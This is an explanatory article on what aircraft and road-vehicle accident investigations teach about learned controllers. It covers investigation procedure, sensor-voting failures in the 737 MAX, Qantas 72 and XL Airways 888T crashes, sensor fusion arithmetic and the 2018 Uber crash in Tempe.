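# Lessons from automation accident investigations for deploying learned controllers in physical systems

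## What accident investigations can tell us about learned controllers

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into physical action, such as braking a car or moving an aircraft's tail surfaces. For most of the history of automation, engineers have written controllers by hand as explicit instructions. In a learned controller, such as the one in a robotaxi, a model trained on data performs at least one of the steps from sensor to action. The model is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with internal numbers that a training program has adjusted to fit examples.

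Hand-written controllers have been failing in aircraft, ships and road vehicles for decades. Official bodies investigate the worst failures and publish reports on how software, sensors and people combined to cause them. These reports are useful to anyone building a learned controller, but not every finding applies directly. Some of the failures came from mistakes in written code, which a trained network does not contain in the same form. Others came from faulty sensors or inattentive people and could happen with any controller. To tell the two kinds apart, a reader needs to know something about what investigators do and where in a machine the network sits.

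### What an official investigation does

Aircraft investigations follow international rules that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted in 1951 as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Clause 3.1 of the tenth edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. The current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), has the same objective. Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator, according to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association. The authority should publish a final report within twelve months if possible, with sections for the facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. It first sends a draft to the countries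 of design, manufacture, registry and operation, and it should append any comments it does not accept.

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents on roads, railways and water as well as in the air, so the same agency examines airliners and automated cars. It takes on about 1,200 aviation cases a year and about 60 in all other modes, and tries to finish each within 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. Its procedural rules describe these investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" (NTSB, 2022), and the U.S. Code bars anyone from using a Board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. One reason to keep safety work separate from blame is that staff need to feel they can report openly and honestly (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*).

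Manufacturers and operators take part in NTSB investigations as "parties" and lend the agency their technical experts. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties check the factual reports, but the agency does the analysis without them. The arrangement is a little uncomfortable, but it is hard to avoid with proprietary software because the company's own engineers may be the only people able to interpret its data. In *Safety in the Skies*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) recommended strengthening the party system.

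Investigators combine recorded data with company documents and interviews. An airliner's flight data recorder stores thousands of parameters, as Winfield and colleagues note. The NTSB can subpoena records, including personal electronic devices, and it alone decides how to test evidence and extract data. When automation is involved, software logs record which commands the system issued, and design documents describe what its makers intended. Investigators can also run the software, or a simulation of the vehicle, on the recorded inputs to check whether their explanation reproduces the recorded behaviour.

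Readers of an accident report need to distinguish causes, contributing factors and safety recommendations. Suppose an automated car brakes late and hits a stopped truck while its driver is looking at a phone. ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, which here include the late braking. A contributing factor is something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. In this case it might be a dirty camera lens or the lack of any check that the driver was watching. A safety recommendation is a proposal for preventing a recurrence, for example that the manufacturer add such a check. It creates no presumption of blame and is not binding. The NTSB cannot order a regulator, airline or manufacturer to adopt its recommendations, according to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*.

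The NTSB's five members vote on the "probable cause" of an accident, according to the agency's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024). Many pilots dislike the term. *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), from the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), objects that the paragraph headed "causes" is often the only one the media read, and that it invites them to blame somebody for a few avoidable errors. Australia, Brazil and several other countries already avoid the term. Lebow and colleagues wanted the NTSB to adopt a broader statement of causation. The dispute matters to designers because a cause such as "the driver failed to monitor the road" gives them little to work on, whereas the contributing factors and recommendations usually name conditions that a different design could change.

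### The control loop and the place of the network

The same car and truck can show how a controller works. Software combines readings from a camera and a radar to estimate that the truck is 40 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. A decision step divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, 4 seconds. This is above the threshold of, say, 3 seconds, so the car does nothing yet. One second later, the gap is 30 metres and the time to collision has fallen to 3 seconds, so the car applies the brakes, which are the actuator (the part that acts on the world). Braking changes the gap, the sensors measure the new gap, and the cycle repeats many times a second, so engineers call this a control loop.

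An error early in the control loop affects every later step. Suppose a car's braking rule is correct and applies the brakes 30 metres from the stopping point. If the distance estimate is always 20 metres too long, the car starts braking with only 10 metres left and must brake three times as hard to stop in time.

A network can handle different parts of this loop. In a perception-only design, it estimates the truck's position and distance from the camera image, and a hand-written rule decides when to brake. An investigator can compare the estimated distance with the true one and read the rule's braking threshold. In a design with learned planning, the network receives the distance and closing speed and chooses how hard to brake. The investigator can still read the distance estimate, but there is no written threshold to read. An end-to-end network turns camera pixels directly into a brake command,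 and the system may contain no number that represents the distance to the truck. Developers can train such a network to output a distance as well, but that alone does not guarantee that the brake command depends on it.

A trained network lacks the written rule for each behaviour that hand-written code has. In hand-written code, an investigator can find the three-second threshold, learn who chose it and ask whether three seconds was enough. A network's behaviour comes from a great many numbers that training has adjusted together, and no single one of them means "brake at three seconds". People still make written choices around the network, such as which examples to collect and which tests to run. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) complain in *Unsafe at any AUC* that developers who regard machine learning as an entirely new kind of software have widely abandoned requirements engineering, the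 practice of setting down beforehand what a system must do. This loss is avoidable, because a team can require the car to stop short of every stopped vehicle, and test whether it does, without being able to point to the rule that makes it stop.

Road vehicles are also classified by how the system and the person divide the driving, regardless of whether the software is learned. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines six levels. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes them in plainer words.

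| Level | Name | The system | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and monitors |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and monitors |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving within set conditions | Must take over on request |
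| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving within limited service areas | Rides |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

Partial automation means Level 2, and an automated driving system is one at Levels 3 to 5. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as particular streets and weather.

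In late 2026, the most visible learned controllers are robotaxis. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Waymo said it carried riders in 14 cities. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Learned models also do part of the work in driver assistance systems, robots, drones and some test aircraft.

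### Whether a lesson transfers

A lesson from an old accident applies to a new machine if the same thing can go wrong again. To find out, an engineer can identify the mechanism the investigators describe, then ask whether it depends on hand-written code and whether training removes it, keeps it or makes it worse.

If a programmer types a car's braking threshold as 0.3 seconds instead of 3, the car brakes far too late. Replacing that rule with a trained network removes the error (though using a network only for perception leaves it in place). Training removes few errors this completely. If the programmer forgot to write a rule for a truck lying across two lanes, the training examples may omit that case too, and the omission is harder to find there because there is no list of cases to check.

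Other failure mechanisms don't depend on code. Kroll and colleagues describe a fault on the Space Shuttle mission STS-124 in which a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, so that each control module interpreted the sensors differently. A network connected to the same circuit would receive the same contradictory signals. Kroll and colleagues also mention a badly formatted security software update that stopped many computers around the world. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes many supposedly independent units fail at once. Learned controllers can fail this way too. For example, robotaxis that run copies of one network share its errors.

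Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, a few engineers warned against launching below the rockets' design temperature range. Managers went ahead, in an organisation that had grown used to accepting degraded results that did no visible harm, a habit Diane Vaughan named the "normalization of deviance". This problem is probably worse with learned controllers, because a network's range is whatever its training examples happened to cover rather than one set by design. Unless the developers work out that range and state it, operators can gradually move outside it with no stated limit to check against.

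### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, finds the comparison with aviation useful. Kroll and colleagues draw on nuclear power and finance as well as aviation. They reject the assumption that AI is so new that safety thinking must start from scratch. They mainly argue that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. Safety depends on how the parts interact, so a good benchmark score for a model is necessary but does not show that the whole system is safe.

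They also object to risk estimates that multiply small probabilities. If a camera system and a radar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000, an engineer who assumes their failures are independent expects both to miss one obstacle in a million. But if the same conditions defeat both, the true figure could be as high as one in 1,000.

Researchers who favour the comparison disagree about the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of defence has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Winfield and colleagues present it as a practical framework. Kroll and colleagues consider it outdated because it assumes that failure is random. If they are right, adding a second layer helps less than one would hope, because a mistaken assumption that put a hole in the first may also have put one in the second.

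Many of the paper's AI examples are decision software, such as a model that used past healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need, which limits its use as a guide to physical machines. This doesn't undermine its general point about interactions, but engineers still have to work out case by case whether a given lesson applies to an end-to-end driving network.

Winfield and colleagues want investigators to treat robot accidents as rigorously as air accidents, but they also give good reasons to be cautious about the comparison. They contrast industrial robots with "social robots", a broad class in which they include autonomous vehicles. Operators of industrial robots take training courses and follow strict protocols, and the robots work in surroundings arranged to suit them. Untrained people, some of them children, use social robots in messy, constantly changing places. Airlines are more like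 factories in this respect, because pilots train for their aircraft and air traffic controllers keep other traffic away, whereas someone who buys a car with partial automation may never have read the manual.

This difference weakens some lessons more than others. When investigators find that a trained crew misunderstood the automation, the finding probably applies even more strongly to ordinary drivers. Remedies like better training or a longer checklist are much less likely to carry over.

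### Limits of the evidence

Investigators open a case only after something has gone wrong, so their reports don't show how often the same conditions ended safely. Twenty reports of crashes after two sensors disagreed, for example, can't establish how dangerous the disagreement is without a count of the flights that landed safely after it. Surgical robotics is one field with a usable total. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey of US reports from 2000 to 2013 that includes 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million procedures, or about 8 reported deaths per 100,000. For industrial robots, they cite 61 deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015 but give no count of operating hours for comparison.

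Accident counts can still help investigators decide where to look. In a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines, also cited by Winfield and colleagues, only about 20% happened while the machine was running automatically without disturbance, and many happened while people were troubleshooting. Near misses can also be informative. ICAO distinguishes a serious incident from an accident only by its result. Airlines and hospitals regularly investigate hundreds or thousands of smaller events a year, though usually within a single organisation.

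Hindsight is a less obvious source of distortion in the reports. IFALPA points out that crews must often decide quickly, on information that may be confusing or incomplete, and that it is easy to judge their decisions afterwards. Operators can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they only partly controlled. Kroll and colleagues give the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash as an example. But hindsight may also affect Kroll and colleagues' own thesis that people knew the hazards behind the great disasters beforehand and did not act. That may well be true, but large organisations receive many warnings, and nobody holds an inquiry into the ones that came to nothing.

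Few of the reports concern learned components. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues counted only six reported deaths since January 2016 in what the press described as self-driving cars, a label that included cars with semi-automated driver assistance. They knew of a shopping-mall security robot that had bruised a child's leg only from a national newspaper, and they found no established process for investigating accidents of that kind.

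## How aircraft automation fails when sensors disagree

A faulty sensor can mislead a learned controller as easily as a hand-written one. Aircraft designers protect against this by fitting two or three redundant sensors for the same quantity and writing logic, called a voter, that compares their readings and chooses the value the controller will use. In five accidents between 2008 and 2019, the aircraft carried at least one working sensor that contradicted the faulty ones, but the software either ignored that sensor or compared the readings in a way that let a wrong value reach the controller.

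### How a voter works

Four of the five accidents involved the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls (loses much of its lift), so many automatic protections depend on the angle. Suppose three sensors read 4.9, 5.1 and 24.9 degrees and the true angle is about 5. The mean is 11.6 degrees, while the median, or middle value, is 5.1 and would still be 5.1 if the bad sensor read 90.

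A voter usually also compares each reading with the median, which here gives differences of 0.2, 0 and 19.8 degrees. It checks these against a threshold, say 3 degrees, because healthy sensors never agree exactly. A gust can briefly push a good sensor over the threshold, so the voter also waits for a persistence time, say one second. During that second it outputs the median, 5.1, and the bad reading does no harm. If the difference lasts the full second, the voter rejects the third sensor for the rest of the flight and uses the other two.

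Designers have to compromise on both the threshold and the wait. If the threshold is tight and the wait is short, the voter rejects good sensors in rough air. Looser settings make it keep a bad sensor for longer, and with a 3-degree threshold it never rejects a sensor that is 2 degrees off.

Two sensors give much weaker protection than three. If two angle-of-attack vanes read 5 and 15 degrees, the software can detect the disagreement but cannot tell from the readings alone which vane is wrong. It can stop using both, hand the problem to a person, or use other evidence such as airspeed. A sensor's self-test sometimes identifies the faulty one, but these tests mostly look for broken circuits and can miss a vane mounted at the wrong angle.

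A system with three sensors also fails if the majority is wrong. Suppose two angle-of-attack sensors freeze at 5 degrees, and the true angle then rises to 16 as the aircraft slows. The median is 5, the working sensor differs from it by 11 degrees, and after a second the voter rejects the only correct reading. This is a common-cause failure, and a fourth sensor of the same type may freeze too.

### How MCAS used its sensor

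The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up and the measured angle exceeded a threshold. It then turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

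*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's investigation agency KNKT, describes how MCAS worked. One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. The aircraft had two flight control computers, each taking its angle of attack from the sensor on its own side, but only one of them ran MCAS on any given flight. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated. MCAS did not use the other sensor's reading, although it was available on the aircraft.

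Pilots could stop MCAS at any moment with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. This reset MCAS, which issued a new command if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back to balance each time. When a sensor was stuck at a high value, the measured angle stayed too high, and any trim the pilot had not corrected carried over to the next cycle.

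On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The old sensor had an intermittent break in its wiring. The aircraft's computers had detected the bad signal and shown warning flags in place of the captain's airspeed and altitude. The replacement had no such electrical fault, but it read 21 degrees too high, and the computers accepted its readings. An installation test should have revealed the bias, but KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, could not establish that the engineer had completed it successfully.

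That evening's flight to Jakarta had the same symptoms as the accident flight. The crew eventually used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards, they reported the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, but not the stall warning or their use of the switches.

Flight 610 took off the next morning with the left sensor still reading about 20 degrees above the right. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, switched on and ran for most of the flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were also wrong, because the computers use angle of attack to correct both. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the controller's figure came from the aircraft's own transponder, so it gave the crew no independent check.

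MCAS first activated when the crew retracted the flaps. The captain extended them again, which kept MCAS inactive until the crew next retracted them. It then activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered it each time and mostly kept the stabiliser above 5 units on the cockpit scale, where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming this had taken. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than a minute. He was pulling on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75. All 189 people on board died.

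### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX left Addis Ababa with both sensors working. Shortly after lift-off, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second while the right stayed near 15, according to the Ethiopian investigators' final report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (EAIB, 2022). The NTSB concluded that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out the NTSB's evidence. The cause matters for preventing the fault but not much for handling it, since any voter would have received the same two readings either way. Even a check on the left sensor alone could have rejected 74.5 degrees as implausible, although it could easily have missed the smaller bias in the Lion Air case.

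Before MCAS activated, the false angle-of-attack reading raised the calculated minimum speed above the displayed speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. The autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds.

Once the flaps were up, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain trimmed briefly, bringing it back to 2.3. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS began again, and he trimmed against it for longer. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The switches stopped the next MCAS command from moving the stabiliser, but left it at 2.3 units, still well nose-down.

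For the next two and a half minutes, the crew pulled with an average force of 94 pounds while the aircraft passed its maximum speed of 340 knots. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. The crew then apparently switched the electric motor back on and made two short trim inputs. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser to 1 unit, and the aircraft dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died.

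Other systems on the 737 MAX did compare data from the two sides of the aircraft. On flight 302, one such check removed the pitch guidance bars from both pilots' displays when the two sides' guidance diverged. This check applied only below 400 feet, so the bars came back as the aircraft climbed. The flight management computer detected that the two airspeeds differed and stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, which controls engine power. It gave the crew no explicit alert, and the engines stayed near take-off power.

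An alert reading "AOA DISAGREE" was supposed to appear when the two angles differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. But KNKT found that the display software had mistakenly tied the alert to an optional indicator that only about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air had not chosen it. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

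Boeing's redesigned MCAS, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in November 2020, compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. It can also activate only once for each period of high angle of attack, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The comparison alone would have disabled MCAS on both accident flights. However, a fault in either sensor now disables MCAS, which is tolerable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

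### Turkish Airlines 1951: a false height

Ten years before the Ethiopian crash, an older 737 crashed after its software relied on one of two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 at about 2,000 feet when its left altimeter began to read minus 8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board found that the autothrottle took its height from this altimeter. It switched to the mode meant for the last moments before touchdown and reduced the engines to idle.

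The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked. It kept the aircraft on the descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell. Each system responded correctly to the height it received, but one was landing the aircraft while the other was still flying the approach. The crew did not notice the problem at first, partly because they had joined the descent path from above and expected low power. The stall warning sounded at about 460 feet. The crew began to add power, but the thrust levers went back to idle, and the crew did not select full thrust until about nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover, and nine people died in the crash.

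The left altimeter marked its data as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch to the other one. Comparing the two altimeters would have shown a gap of nearly 2,000 feet. The same fault could occur in a car whose braking and steering software take their distance estimates from different sensors. Training either program would not fix it, because the error is in how the designers connected them.

### Qantas 72: spikes that passed the filter

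The Airbus A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors and much more thorough voting logic, but that logic still failed on 7 October 2008, when Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched down over the Indian Ocean. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the cause to the rules for handling brief errors.

During a test flight in December 1991, two sensors on one side of an Airbus A340 gave temporarily wrong readings, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right of the fuselage, so both their readings can shift in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways through the air. Airbus redesigned the voting logic for the A330 and A340 to address this. The final version used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and kept sensor 3 mainly for comparison.

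A single bad value can distort an average, so Airbus added a filter. If sensor 1 or 2 moved too far from the median of all three, the computer held its last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the error lasted more than one second, the computer rejected that channel for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, at the end of the 1.2 seconds, it took a new average of sensors 1 and 2 without checking it against the median or applying the usual limit on how fast the value could change.

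On flight 72, one of the three units that process sensor data began to send brief false values, probably because it was attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another. The false angles came and went in less than a second, so the computers never rejected the unit. Two of them fell 1.2 seconds apart. A simulation by Airbus reproduced the result:

| Time since the first spike began | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Angle the computer used |
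|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | Normal | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | False spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |

The median at 1.2 seconds would have been close to the true angle, because the other two channels were working. Instead, two protections against stalling responded to the 26-degree value and together moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. The captain pulled back at once, but his command had no effect for nearly two seconds. The manoeuvre injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A smaller dive followed less than three minutes later.

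The A330 also had three primary flight control computers. Each had two channels that checked each other and ran software written by different teams. This protected against coding mistakes, but the flaw was in the specification that both teams had worked from. When the checks shut down one computer's control of the elevators, another computer took over with the same rule for the angle of attack. Similarly, retraining a network from different random starting values gives little protection against an error that runs through the training data.

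Airbus knew in 1991 that spikes could occur, but in its experience a flight had very few, if any. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, this was the only known case in which the flaw changed an aircraft's path. According to a safety notice from ATSB (2011), Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit does not affect it.

### XL Airways 888T: two frozen sensors

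On 27 November 2008, seven weeks after the Qantas accident, the voting failure that the 1991 test flight had foreshadowed occurred on XL Airways flight 888T. The Airbus A320 was on a check flight off the French coast before its return from a lease. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water three days earlier without protecting the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze at altitude, leaving both stuck at nearly the same cruising angle.

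The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate its stall protection. The protection did not activate because the two frozen sensors gave matching readings, so the system rejected the different reading from the one sensor that was still moving. The aircraft stalled, the crew could not recover, and all seven people on board died.

Airbus had estimated that the probability of two bad channels at once causing a false dive on an A330 or A340 was less than one in a billion per flight hour, according to the ATSB. It based the estimate on failure data from the makers of the units that process the sensor readings. Those data can't be used to estimate the chance that someone hosing down an aircraft will wet two sensors. Ice caused a similar shared failure on Air France 447 in 2009, when it blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

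Several car cameras behind one dirty windscreen can all miss the same pedestrian, and their agreement then looks like confirmation that nobody is there. Adding a different type of sensor usually helps more than adding another camera.

### What designers should do differently

Software should compare the available sources before it acts on any of them. The original MCAS design relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft already had a second. The best argument for that design is that wrong readings are rare. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s, mostly from such failures, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. KNKT still considered this enough for Boeing to have foreseen the problem. Comparing sources adds complexity, and on the A330 the added logic contained a flaw of its own. The record still favours comparing, because the A330's flaw injured many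 people once in 28 million hours, whereas 346 people died on two 737 MAX aircraft within five months.

This rule transfers to learned controllers wherever two sensors measure the same quantity, because the system can compare the readings before passing them to the network. It is harder to apply if a network takes in raw camera and radar data together, since there may be no pair of numbers to compare.

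A function that depends on one source should also have limited authority to move the machine. Boeing limited each MCAS command to 2.5 degrees, but the reset allowed repeated commands to add up to far more. The limit has to cover the total effect over time and leave the person, or a backup controller, enough control to override the function. The same limit works for a learned component because it applies to the command, regardless of how the software produced it. However, it also restrains correct commands. A car that brakes only gently until a second sensor confirms an obstacle will sometimes hit something that the first sensor detected correctly.

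The crew also need to know which measurement is in doubt. On Lion Air 610, one faulty angle-of-attack reading caused a stall warning, disagreeing airspeeds and disagreeing altitudes, but no display showed that the reading was wrong. The first officer spent much of the flight finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. On the Qantas flight, stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, and fault messages scrolled faster than the crew could deal with them. The NTSB has asked the FAA for diagnostic tools that would clarify such indications and rank them by importance. A driverless car has no crew to warn, so any sensor disagreement has to be reported to the part of the system that decides whether to slow down or stop.

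Engineers should test the voter itself with faults that are short, repeated or shared. Testing every combination of inputs to such a complex system is impractical, as Airbus told the ATSB, but a narrower search would have been practical. The A330's computers checked the angle of attack 25 times a second, so trying every spacing between two spikes up to three seconds, and every spike length up to one second, would take fewer than 2,000 runs. It would have been much harder to think of those two variables before the accident than after it.

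To check for shared faults, engineers need a different test, in which they freeze two of three sensors at the same value and then change the true value. This test is at least as important for a learned voter as for a hand-written one, because a voter trained almost entirely on data from healthy sensors may have learned that two matching readings are always right.

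## How learned perception handles conflicting sensors

A car's sensors differ from one another much more than the vanes and altimeters that an aircraft voter compares. A camera records colour and shape but gives no direct measurement of distance. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, but it also picks up reflections from bridges and road signs. Lidar times the return of laser pulses, which gives precise positions but little information about what an object is. Software has to combine their data into one account of the scene, and the car's response to conflicting sensors depends heavily on how it does this.

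### From merged lists to one network

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, which produces a list of objects with their positions and types. Hand-written rules then match objects across the lists. The rules might treat a camera detection and a radar detection less than 2 metres apart as the same car, and ignore a radar detection that has no match. After a crash, an investigator can read each list and each rule.

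Other systems train one network on all the sensors together. BEVFusion, a well-known example, combines cameras and lidar in a bird's-eye view, a grid that represents the ground around the car from above. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, describe how it works:

1. A network extracts features from each camera image. These are numbers that encode visual patterns.
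2. For each pixel, the system estimates a probability for each of many possible distances, and spreads the pixel's features along its line of sight in those proportions.
3. Another network extracts features from the lidar points.
4. The system adds up each set of features vertically, so that both lie on the same flat grid, and stacks them cell by cell.
5. Further layers mix the stacked features and output each object's centre, size, direction and speed.

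The network mixes camera and lidar features before it outputs any object, so there is no separate voting step to inspect. When they are mixed, the camera's estimate of distance exists only as probabilities spread over many pixels. The network may depend on lidar in one scene and on cameras in another, with no written rule for either. An investigator can blank out one sensor and rerun the network to measure how much that sensor mattered in that scene, but the result doesn't predict what the network will do in the next one.

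Some designs keep the evidence from different sensors separate for longer. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) uses three decoders, the parts of a network that output detected objects. One uses camera data, one uses lidar data and one uses both, and a trained router chooses among them for each object. Engineers could run the camera and lidar decoders on every object and log both estimates for comparison.

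### A confident average that neither sensor supports

Suppose camera software places a stopped car 80 metres ahead, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of 2 metres. Radar places it at 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 4. A common method weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation. The camera gets a weight of 1/4, or 0.25, and the radar 1/16, or 0.0625. The combined estimate is:

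(0.25 × 80 + 0.0625 × 40) / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 22.5 / 0.3125 = 72 metres

The combined estimate of 72 metres has a standard deviation of 1 / √0.3125, or about 1.8 metres. That is smaller than either sensor's own, yet the estimate is four of the camera's standard deviations from the camera's reading and eight of the radar's from the radar's reading. If the radar is right, the estimate is 32 metres too long. With that error, a car set to brake at an estimated distance of 30 metres will hit the obstacle before it brakes.

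The combined estimate's standard deviation of 1.8 metres depends only on the two sensors' standard deviations, so it would be the same if the sensors had read 80 and 79 metres. Precision weighting assumes, without checking, that both sensors are measuring the same object and that their errors are independent and of the stated size.

A consistency test does. It divides the squared difference between the readings by the sum of their variances (the squared standard deviations):

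(80 − 40)² / (2² + 4²) = 1600 / 20 = 80

If the assumptions hold and the errors are normally distributed, this score has a mean of 1 and exceeds 6.6 only about 1% of the time. A score of 80 would be practically impossible, so the software should not use the average.

The test cannot identify which sensor is faulty. Both may be working, because the radar may have picked up a sign at 40 metres while the camera correctly located a car at 80. The software can consult lidar, check where it placed the object a moment ago, or act on the nearer reading until it has more evidence. Acting on the nearer reading protects against a real obstacle, but it also makes the car brake for signs. At ten comparisons a second, a 1% false alarm rate gives one false alarm every ten seconds on average, so the software should probably wait for several failed comparisons in a row before responding, as an aircraft voter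 does.

The result also depends on the stated standard deviations. If the camera software had reported a standard deviation of 25 metres instead of 2, the score would have been 2.5 and the weighted average 41 metres, close to the radar reading. The average is a dangerous 72 metres because the camera estimate is 40 metres off but has a stated standard deviation of 2 metres.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

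Sensors can also give conflicting evidence about what an object is. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* is the official account.

The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber's software combined their data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It prioritized some sensors' tracking and more recent observations. It then used the object's class and past positions to predict its path. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane, but it predicted no path for an "other" object and treated it as stationary.

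Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its past positions, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation. The woman's class changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
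| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's path |

Radar had estimated the pedestrian's speed 5.6 seconds before impact. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history or known speed. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres sideways in half a second, so a few retained positions would have shown that she was crossing, however the software classified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because she was not at a crosswalk, and it could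 have predicted her path only by tracking her continuously as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which it could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the system suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

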